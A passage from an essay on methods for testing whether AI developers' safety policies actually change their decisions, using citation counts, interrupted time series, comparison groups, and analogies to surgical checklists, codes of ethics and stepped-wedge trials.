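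The same kind of pressure should apply to the Risk Reports that succeeded the safeguards report. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside commentary on the rewrite, points out that these reports don't block any decision, whatever they conclude. They could affect a pending decision only by making people reluctant to write an uncomfortable explanation. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a section on changes to its risk mitigations since the previous report, so an analyst with internal access could test part of this by listing every change to the filters in a given period and counting how many the next report explained. If staff found that unexplained changes went unnoticed, the warning would presumably stop affecting their decisions.

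A reminder about the next safety report may also carry less weight at other companies. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches and resigned in protest in autumn 2026. Robinson argued that companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that they needed to change their culture, not just specific rules. His account isn't neutral, given why he left. But if he is right, the same reminder could stop a bad idea at one company and be ignored at another.

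### Where the records could come from

A citation study needs records in one place, but most companies spread them across documents, tickets and chat. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets a goal that might help, which is to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and have AI analyse them. The target date is 1 January 2027. The goal appeared in February 2026, and the May version of the roadmap kept the same wording and date. When Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October, the goal was still open and the list of updates did not mention any progress on it, although the company had already finished another goal with the same target date.

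The stated purpose of such a logging system is to detect security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It might record who started a training run and who changed a filter, but leave out the meeting where people argued about those actions. The log would therefore help with the first step, listing the decisions, much more than with finding citations of the policy. It might also make staff more guarded about writing down their doubts about a launch, just as named reading logs might make them more guarded about what they read.

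The records may also have gaps. According to the filing that IBTimes UK describes, Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment. Gaps in the monitoring of AI models reveal little directly about records of human decisions, but the analyst shouldn't assume that a central system contains everything.

Files from existing reviews may be a better place to start. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews a model before using it internally, and that review should produce dated documents about specific decisions. Microsoft has a similar process for a broader set of risks, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) mentions an internal workflow tool meant to bring together the requirements of its responsible AI standard and support the documentation of reviews. If such a tool keeps earlier drafts and edit times, coders could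 see whether a reference to a rule came before or after the decision.

Outsiders could code some of the citations, and they would have less reason than the company's own staff to code doubtful ones generously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed independent evaluators with access to processes, systems and data comparable to what internal risk teams have.

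### Published counts of reviewed projects

Companies publish some figures on how often they review projects, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives some of the most detailed. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team examines AI projects that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria are much broader than the severe risks in a frontier safety policy. The team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same twelve months, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

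These figures show that the process exists and that teams send it a lot of work. Microsoft reports that more than 30% of the 450 cases concerned AI agents or related kinds of autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that 77% of the cases on which the team gave advice in 2024 related to generative AI. But Microsoft's account of the reviews doesn't include the number of projects that it changed, delayed or refused, so readers can't tell how often the reviews affected a decision.

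In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported Microsoft's claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Without a count of these refusals, nobody can compare them with the number of projects reviewed.

The case studies in the 2026 report are more informative. Microsoft describes how staff testing an image generator found that it could depict children when a request only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". They made a specific change, tightening a filter, and accepted that it would block some harmless images. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, Microsoft lists safeguards such as asking users to approve sensitive actions. But it doesn't separate the safeguards that reviewers requested from those the product team already had in mind, so readers can't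 tell which ones could have resulted from the review.

A more useful table would sort the year's cases by outcome: approved as proposed, approved with changes, released to fewer people, refused, or withdrawn before a ruling. It would also need the original proposals, to show how large the changes were. Even then, teams might learn to ask for more than they wanted so that reviewers had something to remove, which would raise the count of altered projects without changing the products much.

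Anthropic has published one small example of a check on what a review adds. It used to run a process over samples of its training data to look for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (October 2026) reported that the process "surfaced nothing beyond what our existing review processes were already catching", and that the company no longer ran it routinely. A count of samples checked would not have shown whether the process added anything. The result doesn't prove that the process was worthless, since it might have caught something rare in a later year.

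### Impact assessments and ritual citations

Governments face the same problem with impact assessments, which are studies of a proposal's likely effects that officials complete before approving it. US federal agencies, for example, must prepare an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The law requires them to consider the effects but not to choose the least damaging option. Because the statement is mandatory, if approvals often cited it, that would show mainly that officials followed the procedure.

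Checking instead whether decisions match what the assessments recommend would not show whether the assessments influenced them, because a decision can come before its assessment. An official who picks a route for a road in January and commissions a study of it in March may well get a study that supports the route. To detect influence, a researcher needs to know which option the official preferred before the study began and how the final plan differed. A change in the route or a new condition on the permit would be some evidence. She would still miss projects that developers had redesigned beforehand to get through the assessment easily, and early filter-building leaves the same gap in an AI developer's records.

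A company that makes citation a target can create the same situation. Suppose the invented company tells managers that it will track how often their memos mention the safety policy. Someone adds a line to the memo template confirming that the decision is consistent with the policy, and AI writing tools start filling it in automatically. The following year all 200 decisions cite the policy, so both the headline rate and the in-scope rate reach 100%. If nothing else has changed, four decisions still go with a changed option, and the rate of visible change is still 5%.

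The new line may do some good, because a manager who has to confirm something might occasionally check it first. But it makes the measure worse, because the four citations that mattered are now among 200 instead of 52, and an honest mention of the policy looks much like the standard text. Coders can exclude sentences that match the template word for word, and count only those that name a requirement and say what it meant for the decision. That helps until managers learn what the coders count. Keeping the results out of performance reviews and collecting them from an unpredictable sample of decisions is safer, because a manager then gains little by mentioning the policy for show.

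## Did decisions change after the policy was adopted?

In a before-and-after comparison, the analyst measures the same feature of the company's decisions before and after the policy took effect. This can pick up decisions that the policy changed even if nobody cited it, because the analyst counts what the company did rather than what people wrote. The earlier period stands in for D₀, the decision the company would have taken without the policy. This is risky because a lot else changes at an AI developer in two years.

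### Choosing what to count

Comparing decisions before and after the policy was adopted requires an outcome that exists in both periods. Citations of the policy don't qualify, since nobody could cite it before the company wrote it, but the four outcomes below do.

| Outcome | How to count it in both periods | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Days from final evaluation to launch | Dates from the test logs and the release tool | Longer tests, or a rush to match a competitor |
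| Share of launches held | Launches that the company delayed, restricted or cancelled for safety reasons, divided by all launches proposed | More dangerous models |
| Safeguards in place at release | A fixed list of safeguards, checked against what was running on release day | Customers who ask for the same safeguards |
| Safety staffing | Share of technical staff who work on evaluations and safeguards | Managers who give old jobs new titles |

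The analyst should write down which direction she expects the outcome to move. The time from evaluation to launch gets longer if a policy makes people wait for missing filters, but it may get shorter if the policy makes them build the filters early. An analyst who would count either result as success will nearly always find success. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) similarly recommend that health researchers decide in advance what pattern of change to look for, because picking the pattern that fits the data best makes it easier to mistake random variation for an effect.

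A new policy can also change how a company records its decisions. If the policy introduces a form for logging launch holds, the number of logged holds will jump in the month it takes effect, even if the company delays no more launches than before. The analyst can avoid this problem by using records that the policy didn't change, such as planned and actual release dates.

### A comparison of 24 launches

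In a hypothetical example, a company proposed 12 major launches before its policy took effect and 12 afterwards. It held back two of the first 12 and five of the second 12, so the share held back rose from 17% to 42%. The company could truthfully say that the rate had more than doubled.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the policy had made no difference. The test keeps the total at seven holds and treats every way of distributing them over the 24 launches as equally likely. Of the 346,104 possible ways, 64,152 (18.5%) put two holds or fewer in the first period. A gap at least this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

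The policy could still have had an effect. A 95% confidence interval for the change in the hold rate runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 54, so the data are consistent with no effect and with a very large one. With two holds in the first period, the company would have needed eight in the second for the p-value to drop below 0.05. Even if the policy had raised the chance of a hold from 2 in 12 to 5 in 12, a comparison of this size would give a p-value below that threshold only about one time in seven.

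Waiting for more launches would take years. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives a typical interval of roughly 2.5 to 3.3 months between benchmark advances at eight leading AI developers. If major launches are about as frequent, 24 of them would take five to six and a half years. By late 2026, Anthropic's policy had existed for only about three years.

Smaller decisions, such as changes to filters, may come up hundreds of times a year. If the company held 20 of 120 such proposals before the policy and 50 of 120 afterwards, the shares would be the same as in the launch example, but the p-value would be far below 0.001.

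That calculation treats the 240 decisions as independent, which they probably aren't, because one cautious manager may handle ten of them. If each manager makes ten decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same manager is 0.2, the 240 decisions carry about as much information as 86 independent ones:

240 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 86

That would still be enough to distinguish this change from chance. A more serious problem is that small decisions may not resemble large ones. A company could follow its policy strictly when a customer wants an exemption and ignore it when the year's most important model is late. Small, frequent decisions therefore give good evidence about everyday practice but weaker evidence about the launches that worry people most.

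### Separating the policy from an existing trend

If holds were already becoming more common before the policy, comparing the averages before and after it would attribute the whole increase to the policy. An interrupted time series accounts for the existing trend by using many measurements from each period. The analyst fits a trend to the measurements from before the policy, extends it past the start date, and checks whether the later measurements depart from it. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call the method arguably the "next best" choice when researchers can't assign the intervention at random.

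Lopez Bernal and colleagues use Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, as an example. From 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar events, they estimated that admissions fell by 11% after the ban. Few outcomes at an AI developer are as easy to study, because the ban had a clear start date, its health effect was likely to appear quickly, and there were hundreds of admissions each month.

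The standard model is

Yₜ = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·Dₜ + b₃·(t − T₀)·Dₜ + eₜ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yₜ | The outcome in month t, such as the average days from evaluation to release |
| t | Months since the start of the data, counting the first month as 0 |
| T₀ | The month in which the policy takes effect |
| Dₜ | A switch that equals 0 before T₀ and 1 from T₀ onwards (unrelated to the decisions D₀ and D₁) |
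| b₀ | The level of the outcome at the start |
| b₁ | The monthly trend before the policy |
| b₂ | The immediate jump or drop when the policy takes effect |
| b₃ | The change in the monthly trend afterwards |
| eₜ | Variation that the model doesn't explain |

In an invented example with 24 months of data, the policy takes effect in month 12. The average wait from evaluation to release starts at 10 days (b₀) and grows by half a day each month (b₁). In month 12, the wait jumps by three days (b₂), and from then on it grows by an extra 0.2 days a month (b₃). By month 23, the old trend alone would give a wait of 21.5 days. The model gives 26.7, so the estimated effect in that month is 5.2 days.

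Comparing the averages of the two years would show an increase of about 10 days. Six of those days come from the trend before the policy, and about four come from the break when the policy was adopted.

The (t − T₀) in the last term is easy to get wrong. The 2016 tutorial originally printed the equation with t instead, and a *Corrigendum* (2020) fixed it because readers could misinterpret the results. With plain t, the model fits equally well, but b₂ no longer measures the jump at month 12. In this example b₂ would be 0.6 days instead of three, and an analyst who read it as the immediate effect would report that the policy had almost no immediate effect.

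The model also assumes that the old trend would have continued, an assumption about D₀ that the later data can't confirm. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, and unless the analyst checks and adjusts for this, the estimates will look more precise than they are. With four major launches a year, she could hardly estimate a trend, so the method suits the smaller decisions much better.

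### Comparing with people who don't have the policy yet

A comparison group can show what else was changing at the time. An invented company applies its policy in January to the team that sells model access to businesses, and in July to the team that runs its consumer app. In the first half of the year, the business team holds 30% of proposed changes, up from 10% in the previous six months. The consumer team, which doesn't have the policy yet, goes from 12% to 22%. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 10 percentage points:

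(30 − 10) − (22 − 12) = 10

This estimate assumes that holds on the two teams would have risen or fallen in parallel without the policy. The analyst can check whether they did in earlier years, and she should find out why the business team went first. If it went first because its products were the riskiest, its holds might have risen faster anyway. July offers another test, because if the policy is increasing holds, they should rise on the consumer team then too.

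The teams can also influence each other. If engineers on the consumer team have seen the policy and started to follow it, the policy caused part of their 10-point rise, and subtracting the whole rise understates the policy's effect.

A company that applies its policy everywhere on the same day has no group without the policy to compare against, but it can compare decisions the policy covers with those it doesn't, using the list of in-scope and out-of-scope decisions from a citation study. If releases outside the policy's scope started taking longer at the same time, the company had probably slowed down for some other reason, such as a shortage of engineers.

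Lopez Bernal and colleagues also mention studying what happens when an intervention is withdrawn. Anthropic's switch in February 2026 from required safeguards to public goals is a partial test of this kind. If the requirement had kept safeguards on schedule, they might now arrive later relative to launches than before. But Anthropic has made few major launches since the switch, and their circumstances differed from earlier ones in many other ways.

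Choosing the comparison group at random would address many of these problems, but it requires an experiment. Comparing whole companies is much harder because those that adopt a policy early may already have been more careful.

### What else changes at an AI developer

Models become more capable from one launch to the next, so a company would probably hold back more of them over time even without a policy. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies may have done this because of their policies, but they might have added the safeguards because of the test results alone.

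An interrupted time series can account for this if the danger grows steadily, but the danger may rise suddenly instead. A company might hold back almost no launches until one model does alarmingly well on a biology test. If that happens in the month the policy takes effect, the whole jump in held launches will look like an effect of the policy. Comparing launches with similar test results before and after adoption can correct for this, but not if the company had no models above the threshold before it adopted the policy.

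Companies often adopt policies around the same time as a new law or an incident, sometimes because of it. For example, OpenAI's August 2026 policy rewrite followed the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a comparison of OpenAI's decisions before and after the rewrite would also reflect any effect of the breach. More data wouldn't separate the two effects, because the events happened so close together.

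Staff may also act on a policy before its official date. If they see a draft in March and start building filters for a policy that takes effect in June, the "before" period already contains some of the effect, and the comparison will understate it. They might also rush out a risky launch in May to avoid the new rules. Holds would then be unusually rare just before the policy and would seem to rise sharply afterwards. Excluding a few months on each side of the date helps with both problems, but a company with four launches a year might have to drop two from the comparison.

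Competitors copy each other, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable. *AISPA* (2026) examined system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, across six generations of models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The number of passages that protect users rose from 26 to 81 at Anthropic, from 25 to 83 at OpenAI and from 5 to 21 at xAI. If Anthropic or OpenAI had introduced an internal rule on system prompts midway through, comparing it with the other would have suggested that the rule had no effect. The rule might have had no effect, or the other company might have copied the changes it produced.

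The companies also revise their policies often, so a variable that switches once from 0 to 1 describes the changes poorly. Some revisions may not be announced, and *Silent Revision* (2026) looks for undisclosed changes that developers made to such documents. Treating each of Anthropic's 2026 versions as a separate intervention would leave perhaps one launch per version. It's usually better to follow a single requirement, such as the rule that certain filters must work before release, from the day it took effect until someone changed it.

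### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist seemed to work extremely well in one before-and-after study and hardly at all in a much larger one. The surgical team confirms the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They include the patient's identity, allergies and whether someone has given antibiotics on time.

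Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both changes were statistically significant.

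A much bigger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures from a three-month period before checklists were introduced at 101 hospitals with 106,370 from a three-month period after. It excluded the three months on either side of each hospital's start date. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

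| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The Ontario result is compatible with a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the checklist nearly halves deaths wherever a hospital introduces it.

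One explanation is that many Ontario hospitals officially adopted the checklist but did not consistently follow it. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports doubts about such self-reported figures from Leape, a Harvard public health researcher who wrote the editorial published alongside the Ontario study. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. There, the odds of death fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of completing the checklist, since staff may find it easier to finish when an operation is going well.

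The original eight hospitals and the Ontario hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. Each of the original eight had a local researcher leading the project and the support of its administration, and the researchers told each site where its existing practice was weak. Ontario didn't require formal team training. Still, 97 of its 101 hospitals said they had used an educational program or some other special measure, so a lack of training can't be the whole explanation, unless many of those programs were also reported but mostly not carried out.

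The original study may also have overstated the effect, because Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group. They recognised that staff might perform better because they knew researchers were watching, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room. They also tracked six safety steps to see whether practice had changed. At one hospital, staff performed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, might explain the fall, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

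Ontario also had less room for improvement. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, partly because most of the Ontario operations didn't involve a hospital stay.

Later research hasn't settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in postoperative adverse events. A Scottish study by Ramsay and colleagues had a stronger design, because it tracked trends before, during and after the checklist's introduction and compared surgical patients with patients who didn't have surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises the results: surgical deaths fell much faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist than before, and the other patients showed no similar improvement. That makes a general improvement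 in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety program, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

An analyst who recorded only the policy's adoption date and the final outcome would face the same ambiguity. If nothing changed, she couldn't tell whether the policy was useless or nobody had used it. The measures of understanding and citation in the previous sections can help her tell which. The policy itself is probably weak if decision-makers understood it, raised it in time and still made the same choices, but if they never opened it, the company hasn't really tested it.

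Early adopters may also not show how a policy will work at other companies. A company whose founders chose to write a policy resembles the eight hospitals that volunteered, while a company that publishes one because a law requires it is more like a hospital in Ontario and may benefit much less from the same text.

### Studies of AI developers

No published study appears to compare an AI developer's decisions before and after it adopted a safety policy. The closest work scores companies on their public promises or transparency.

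In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

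These scores measure only the compliance that companies made public. Wang and colleagues didn't score what the companies were doing before they signed, so they couldn't measure a change. Some points may be for work done before signing, because the automated searches went back to the beginning of 2023 and the first companies signed that July. The scoring also took a lot of judgement. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them. If each gave a point about half the time, Cohen's kappa would be only around 0.5.

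The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that committing earlier led companies to do more, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. They suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, most of the gap existed before anyone signed, which is the problem with comparing companies that choose when to adopt. They suggest that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did.

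*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores out of 100 of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Three points are very few for a time series, and the method changed between them. In 2024 companies could submit information they hadn't published before, which produced much of the rise. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and covered a partly different set of companies, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13. A study that used these scores to test safety policies adopted in late 2023, without accounting for these changes, might conclude that the policies worked for a year and then stopped. The index also measures what companies disclose, which can change without any change in which models they release.

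A developer could do better with its own records, particularly if it started collecting them before the next policy revision. It could log every proposed release for six months before a new requirement takes effect, recording the planned date, the safeguards ready at that point and the latest test results. It would need to keep the same log, with the same definitions, for at least six months afterwards. There would still be few major launches, but the log would show what each team had intended to do before the requirement applied, which is very hard to reconstruct later.

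## Can an experiment show what the policy does?

An experiment that applies a policy at random can separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes around the same time, which a before-and-after comparison can't easily do. Suppose an analyst could flip a coin for each of 200 proposed filter changes and apply the policy only when it came up heads. Cautious managers, risky models and impatient customers would be spread roughly equally across the two groups, and a new law or an incident elsewhere would affect both groups alike. If decisions in the two groups differed by more than chance could explain, the policy would be the likely cause.

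An AI developer can't test its whole safety policy by randomly choosing which launches it applies to. Staff who know a threshold can't forget it when they work on an exempt launch. A company that has publicly promised safeguards for dangerous models would break that promise by skipping them on half its launches, and in some places it might break the law. It would also have only a few major launches a year to randomise.

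### What a company can randomise

A company can keep the policy in force everywhere and randomise how people come into contact with it.

| What chance decides | What the trial would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reviewer gets the policy text with a case file | Whether having the text at hand changes the judgement | Reviewers may already know the policy |
| Whether a reminder goes out before a decision meeting | Whether people overlook a rule they know | They may still remember it at the next meeting |
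| Who takes a training course in January and who takes it in July | Whether the course changes later decisions | People who took the course talk to those who haven't |
| When each team must start naming the relevant clause in its decision form | Whether having to find the clause changes what the team proposes or approves | There are few teams to compare |

These trials don't measure whether the policy itself changes decisions, because the comparison group also works under it. A trial of reminders, for example, estimates only the effect of the reminders. They might have no effect because nobody follows the policy, or because everybody already remembers it.

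### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment much like the one in the table's first row. It tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people in computing, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US who had at least five years' experience.

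Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, short descriptions of situations that call for a decision. Most came from questions programmers had posted online. In one, a developer who wants to keep working can either download data to a personal hard drive and go home or stay late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

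The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. The result didn't change when the researchers left out the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

The code could have made little difference on the hard-drive question, because only 6 of the 56 professionals who didn't see it chose to download the data. Of the 49 who saw it, 5 did. The code could have had a larger effect in another vignette, about software that evades a test, like the program Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions inspections. The published counts imply that 21 of the 56 professionals without the code (38%) were willing to build the software, compared with 21 of the 49 with it (43%).

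Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen scandal in that vignette, and none of them would build the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of similar cases in the news might work better than a code of ethics. That would be worth testing, but students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may have been more careful anyway.

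### How far the result carries over

The ACM code consists of general principles, and most developers probably know without reading it that cheating on a test is wrong. A safety policy includes rules that nobody could work out from conscience alone, such as which test result requires which filter. Showing people a threshold could therefore change their decisions much more than showing them the code. Some of that effect would be fairly trivial, though, because a reviewer given a rule and a case together will tend to apply the rule, as in an open-book exam.

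The participants also had nothing at stake. The experiment measured what they said they would do, and someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the answer may choose the responsible option with or without a code. When a launch is worth a lot of money, a firm rule might matter more, or people might look harder for a way around it.

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, by Kaptein and Schwartz, describes a 1982 experiment with a scenario in which a boss pressures an employee to sign a report that makes a break-even project look profitable, and to destroy the correct figures. One group learned that the company's code had no provision for this. The other learned that the code granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz think the boss had more influence than the code, though the code may still have had some.

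A committee might respond to a policy differently from an individual. If one member knows the relevant clause and mentions it, the whole group can act on it, so a policy that changes few individual judgements might change more collective ones. The policy could also have less effect on a committee than on individuals if the member who knows the clause is junior and a more senior member wants the launch.

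The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate effect. If half of the professionals without the code would choose a particular action, the code would have to shift that share by about 26 percentage points for groups of 49 and 56 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. Correcting for 11 separate tests raises that threshold. On the vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 31 points, so the code could have had a useful effect that the experiment missed. A trial of a safety policy could detect smaller effects with the same number of people by establishing beforehand which answer the policy requires in each case, and then analysing all the cases together.

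### Why studies of business codes disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz's 2008 review covers companies' own codes of conduct, and it sorts 79 empirical studies by what they found.

| Finding | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Codes are effective | 28 | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 13 | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 26 | 33% |
| Mixed results | 11 | 14% |
| Codes may be counterproductive | 1 | 1% |

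These counts are approximate. The review lists one 1987 work under three of the findings and a 2003 work under two. It also counts one study as positive even though, according to its own text, the respondents had seen no improvement in behaviour.

Kaptein and Schwartz attribute much of the disagreement to researchers studying different things under the same name. Some defined a code as a set of specific rules, others as a statement of values. An effective code could mean one that reduced fraud or one that improved the company's reputation. The methods also differed, and 61% of the studies asked people what they thought happened in practice. Questionnaires tended to give more favourable results than other methods. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the code changed anyone's behaviour.

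Only five of the studies used laboratory experiments. Studies of students tended to find less benefit than studies of managers and employees. Kaptein and Schwartz suggest this is because many of the student studies tested decisions immediately after the students had read a code. They consider this "a rather simplistic approach", since a code may take years to become part of how a company works. The same criticism applies to the later ACM experiment.

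One of the five experiments did find an effect. In 1979, Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students whose letter from the company president supported ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter didn't mention it. The ACM code was also only a text, but it didn't come from a boss. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found that the existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour he studied. A fuller model explained 32% by including the code's content, how the company communicated it and whether managers supported it. A trial at an AI developer could therefore vary who sends the policy text as well as who receives it.

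### Staggered start dates

A stepped-wedge trial gives every group the change eventually and lets chance decide the order. *The batched stepped wedge design* recommends it for changes that nobody can take back, such as training. Six invented teams could begin naming the relevant clause in their decision forms on this schedule:

| Teams | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
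| A and B | Old form | New form | New form | New form |
| C and D | Old form | Old form | New form | New form |
| E and F | Old form | Old form | Old form | New form |

The analyst can compare different teams in the same quarter, and each team with its own past. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, call these vertical and horizontal comparisons. Vertical comparisons keep the benefit of random assignment. In horizontal comparisons, a trend can look like an effect, because decisions on the new form come, on average, from five months later in the year. Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw (2019), in *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, therefore want researchers to report how they adjusted for time. They also ask about contamination, which here would happen if an engineer moved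 from team A to team E and brought the new habit along.

Hargreaves and colleagues think the design is easiest to justify when an organisation is introducing a change in phases anyway and there is real doubt about its effect. The new form fits that description because all six teams remain bound by the policy whichever form they use.

The share of proposals that change between first draft and approval would be a better outcome measure for this trial than citations, because the new form produces citations automatically. People who can't see which form a team used should judge those changes, because *The stepped wedge trial design*, a review of such trials, raises particular concern about assessors who know which groups have already switched. Teams shouldn't learn their start date long in advance, because they might rush proposals through on the old form.

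With only six teams, chance would put the two most cautious teams first about one time in 15. *Divergent confidence intervals among pre-specified analyses in the HiSTORIC stepped wedge trial* advises caution when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event and there are few groups, as at a company whose teams each have two or three proposals a year.

### The SPIRIT trial

*Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019) describes SPIRIT, a stepped-wedge trial in six Australian health policy agencies. The trial tested a year-long program to help officials use research, with workshops, forums for leaders, emails from chief executives and practice with systems such as commissioning a quick review of the evidence. Two agencies, chosen at random, started in each of three successive six-month periods, and the researchers took measurements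 every six months for 30 months.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff confidence in using research (scale from 7 to 35) | +1.58 points | 0.12 to 3.05 |
| Agency tools and systems for using research (total score) | +2.18 points | 0.21 to 4.14 |
| Odds that staff used research to develop policy content | × 0.94 | 0.23 to 3.89 |
| Odds that staff used research to persuade others | × 5.03 | 1.46 to 17.39 |

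Confidence and systems improved, but research use did not increase overall. Williamson wrote in an earlier conference abstract, *Supporting Policy In Health with Research*, that the primary aim was to find out whether agencies accessed, appraised, generated and used research more when developing policies. By that standard the result was mostly disappointing, though the intervals are wide enough to include large effects.

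The third row also shows why the comparison group matters. The share of staff who said they had used research to develop policy content rose from 77% before the program to 89% after it. In a before-and-after study, the program would have looked successful. Once the analysis accounted for changes over time, the estimated effect was close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative.

Only the use of research to persuade others clearly increased. The Sax Institute's *Expert Panel Documents and Instructions*, a scoring guide from the trial, groups this with symbolic use and describes it as lending weight to "pre-existing preferences and actions". Williamson and colleagues are more positive about it, because officials have to convince senior staff and stakeholders before anything can change. Both readings are plausible, and the survey can't show which is right.

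SPIRIT had a measure based on policy documents, which would have been more informative than asking staff. But a document could take more than a year to develop, so the researchers concluded that the measure wouldn't reliably detect change in the time available. The results on use therefore rest on self-reports, and only 56% of eligible staff responded to the survey. An AI developer could avoid the delay by studying decisions that are made within weeks, such as exemptions from filters.

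An experiment should also change one thing at a time. Haynes, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Policymakers’ experience of a capacity-building intervention*, note that researchers often can't tell which parts of a combined program worked. A company that introduced training, reminders and a new form together would have the same difficulty.

### A proposed trial using past cases

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It would test whether the policy text changes the judgement of people who make or prepare decisions the policy covers.

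1. The analyst selects ten past decisions in five matched pairs. The two cases in a pair have similar users, deadlines and commercial pressure, but the policy requires a hold in one and allows the company to go ahead in the other. She removes names, the real outcome and every mention of the policy.
2. Forty reviewers read all ten files and record a provisional decision on each: proceed, add safeguards first, delay or refuse.
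3. Chance divides the reviewers into two groups of 20. One group receives the relevant pages of the policy. The other receives an equally long text with no bearing on the cases, such as a guide to writing launch memos.
4. Everyone looks at the files again and records a final decision.

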